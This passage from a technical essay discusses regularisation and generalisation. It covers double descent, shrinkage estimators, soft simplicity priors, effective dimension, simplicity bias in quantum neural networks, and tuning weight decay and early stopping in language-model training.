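| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 490 | 13.6 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, going from 250 to 490 examples multiplies the error by 18. With the best penalty, the error falls steadily. The 2020 paper proves that, with tuned regularisation, adding examples never increases the error for Gaussian data of this kind, and neither does adding parameters in a related linear model. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, tuning the weight decay removed most of the peak in error, though no single value was best for every width.

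Tuning the regularisation strength λ does not always prevent error from rising as training examples are added. In one counterexample, each input has two coordinates, only one of which is non-zero. One coordinate predicts the output exactly, and the other appears in 2% of examples, with an output of 20 or −20 at random. The noisy coordinate needs a stronger penalty than the reliable one, but both share the same λ. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected error above the noise rises from about 0.157 with one example to 0.179 with two.

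Double descent shows that a good model does not need a limited number of parameters, but the penalty can still be too weak or too strong. In the linear model with 490 examples, the error is 13.6 with no penalty, 0.40 with λ = 125, and 1 with an infinite penalty.

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) also doubt that double descent matters much in practice. They note that the usual regularisation and early stopping should remove it, and that studies of how language models improve with size generally do not find it. The point about regularisation fits the results with tuned penalties, but the regularisation has to be strong enough to remove the peak. In the 2019 experiments, data augmentation only moved it towards larger networks.

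### Flexible models with a soft preference

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects to the idea that a model must give up flexibility in order to generalise. He recommends a model that can represent almost anything, together with a soft preference for simple solutions among those that fit. His main example is a polynomial of high degree, with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

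Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is here the growth rate of the penalty.

Suppose a polynomial of degree 15 has to pass through the single point (1, 1). If the penalty weights all 16 squared coefficients equally, it is smallest when each coefficient is 1/16, and the prediction at x = 2 is about 4,096. If the weight instead grows by a factor of γ = 10 with each power of x, the same set of functions is allowed, but the coefficients become about 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and the prediction is 1.125. Raising the degree to 150 increases the first prediction to about 2 × 10^43 and hardly changes the second.

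Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2, degree 15, and degree 15 with a penalty that favours low powers on three regression problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every training set size. He used the same idea to explain a textbook result from 2006, in which Bayesian model selection chose a polynomial of intermediate degree. The textbook's prior treated all the coefficients alike, so high-degree polynomials were unlikely to produce the data. A prior that favours low powers could have supported an arbitrarily high degree.

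The approach also works for symmetries of the data. Wilson describes residual pathway priors, which encourage a network to respect a symmetry without forcing it to. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, a network with these priors did about as well as one with the symmetry built in. It did much better than the built-in version when the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

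Wilson's examples are good evidence against limiting the function set as a general rule. He also calls the trade-off between bias and variance a "misnomer", because some models keep both low. The shrinkage example shows how this is possible. Suppose we shrink the average of the four observations towards a guess g instead of towards zero. The squared bias becomes (1 − c)²(θ − g)², and the best c gives these errors:

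- With g = 0.9, close to the true value of 1, the error is about 0.01.
- With g = 0, it is 0.5.
- With g = −1, it is 0.8.

A preference in the right direction lowers the total error far more than tuning the strength of a poor one. But reaching each of these errors still requires the right c, and Wilson's polynomial needs a suitable γ. If γ is too close to 1, the fit uses high powers again, and if γ is very large, the model can hardly use them even when they are needed to fit the data. A soft preference removes the need to choose a model size, but its strength and direction still matter.

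Wilson argues that larger networks often have a stronger preference for simplicity, so flexibility and bias can increase together. As evidence, he cites findings that larger networks compress to smaller files after training. He attributes this to flat, simple solutions filling a growing share of weight space as networks grow. This explanation is less well supported than the compression finding because it relies partly on the early guess-and-check results, which Peleg and Hein later disputed.

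### Which balance the claim concerns

Three different quantities appear in arguments about balance:

- A hard limit on the function set rules some functions out altogether. A polynomial of degree 2 cannot represent a cubic curve, whatever the data.
- A soft preference makes some functions harder to reach but leaves them possible. Weight decay and Bayesian priors work this way.
- The capacity in use after training is the effective dimension at the weights where training ends.

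Wilson measures the capacity in use by

N = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α),

where the hᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and α is the strength of regularisation. A direction counts as almost one parameter if its curvature is far above α, and as almost none if it is far below. In the shrinkage example there is one direction, with curvature n and α = λ = 4 in matching units, so N = n/(n + 4). This is the shrinkage factor itself. The estimate uses half a parameter with four observations and 0.9 of one with 36, although in both cases it could take any value.

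The U-shaped curve in textbooks concerns a hard limit on capacity, and double descent and Wilson's examples undermine that version of the idea. Hoogland's claim concerns the capacity a network uses. So does the suggestion by Ziyin and colleagues that an intermediate degree of symmetry is best, because removing symmetries from the training objective doesn't change which functions the network can represent. The capacity in use results from the data, the architecture and the preference for simpler functions, rather than being set directly. Similarly, minimising Bayesian free energy favours a region of higher dimension only once the data justify it.

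The size of the function set and the capacity in use can move in opposite directions. Wilson trained ResNet-18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The effective dimension rose until the networks could fit the training data. As width increased further, the function set kept growing, but the effective dimension and the test loss both fell. An intermediate capacity in use can therefore be best even when the largest network generalises best.

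### A test with quantum networks

In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Jessica Pointing tested whether quantum neural networks with more simplicity bias are less expressive. These networks load the input into a quantum state, apply operations with adjustable parameters and measure the result. Pointing compared four ways of loading the input, known as encodings. She drew the parameters at random and recorded which functions of a few bits each network computed.

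| Encoding | How it loads the bits | Functions of three bits it can express | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | One bit per quantum bit | All 256 | None |
| ZZ feature map | As angles of rotation | All 256 | Lopsided outputs, and parity |
| Random ReLU transform | Through a random ReLU layer | All 256 | Lopsided outputs |
| Amplitude | As the coefficients of the quantum state | At most 254 | Simple functions |

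Pointing also used guess-and-check to fit 16 of the 32 possible five-bit inputs and measured the error on the other 16. With basis encoding, the error was about 50% for every target, as expected without a bias. With amplitude encoding, the error rose with the target's complexity. The ZZ feature map did well on parity but was close to chance on some fairly simple functions that output about as many ones as zeros.

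Only amplitude encoding had a real simplicity bias, and it was also the only encoding that could not express every function. It could not express parity or its negation on three bits, and it missed at least 5,612 of the 65,536 functions on four bits. Pointing concludes that the results suggest a trade-off between bias and expressivity.

The encoding rules out the missing functions, independently of any preference for simple functions. The measured value is a quadratic function of the state's coefficients, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of that value. For any quadratic function of three bits, the sum of its values on the four inputs with an even number of ones equals the sum on the other four. If the sign matched parity, one sum would be positive and the other negative, so no quadratic function can compute parity.

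A preference for some functions also need not exclude others. For example, a learner could pick one of the two constant functions half of the time and any of the 256 functions at random the other half. It would strongly prefer simple functions, yet every function would have a probability of at least 1/512.

The trade-off does not carry over to ordinary networks. Pointing's comparison network had a simplicity bias, and she describes such networks as still highly expressive. The seven-bit network that Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled also had both properties.

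### Setting the balance in practice

The best shrinkage factor depends on θ, which is unknown, and the best regularisation for a network also depends on unknown quantities. Practitioners therefore train with several settings and keep the one with the lowest error on validation data. With 10,000 validation examples and an error rate of 5%, chance moves the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points, so smaller differences are weak evidence that one setting is better than another. Settings near the best one often do almost as well. In the shrinkage example with n = 4, using c = 0.4 or 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the error only from 0.5 to 0.52.

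In recent measurements of weight decay, as in the example, the best setting depended on the data. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) finds that without label noise, weaker regularisation was better over the whole range tested, whereas with noise there seemed to be an optimum. The shrinkage formula behaves similarly, since its best factor is 1 when σ² = 0.

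Language models used to be trained on most of their text only once, but computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly consider repeating it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that with a fixed amount of text, adding parameters or passes through the data eventually causes overfitting. The best weight decay was 30 times the standard value. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a weight decay of 0.1 was best with little computation, and that stronger values became best as computation grew and data became scarcer. With 400 million tokens (word fragments) of unique text, the best value levelled off at 1.0, and 3.0 was never best. When there was enough data to use each token only once, stronger weight decay always made the loss worse.

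Weight decay cannot be tuned separately from the learning rate η and the batch size B. In AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay, so the influence of a past step fades over about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 10,000 steps. If each batch has a million tokens and the whole run uses D = 100 billion, the weights mainly reflect the last tenth of the data. This fraction is

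B/(ηλD).

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Power Lines* that, for a fixed model and dataset, the best weight decay doubles when the batch size doubles, as keeping the fraction constant predicts. They also found that the best fraction varies with the number of tokens per parameter. Weight decay thus controls how long earlier training steps influence the weights, as well as how strongly training favours small weights. Part of the benefit of a much larger weight decay may come from shortening that influence. The learning rate and batch size also affect the balance through mini-batch noise, which can draw neurons into symmetric states.

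Early stopping works much like shrinkage. If gradient flow starts at zero and moves towards the average of the observations at a rate equal to the remaining distance, after time t it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of the initial distance. Stopping at t ≈ 0.7 gives c = 0.5, and stopping at t ≈ 2.3 gives c = 0.9.

The best stopping time can be harder to find in neural networks. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, the test error fell and then rose, so stopping early helped. In large networks, it fell, rose and fell again. In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have given a higher test error.

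Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute this second descent to parts of the network learning at different speeds. Each part has its own best stopping time, and the total error combines their U-shaped curves. When they adjusted the step sizes of different layers so that the curves lined up, the second descent disappeared and early stopping gave better results. A single stopping time had been a poor compromise for the same reason that a single penalty failed on the reliable and noisy coordinates.

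Other methods can improve on the best setting of weight decay. Kim and colleagues trained several language models independently and combined their predictions. The combined models reached a lower loss than any single regularised model could, however large. Using this method with tuned weight decay made training on 200 million tokens about five times as data-efficient as their baseline. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that randomly masking parts of the input also helps, even when weight decay is already strong.
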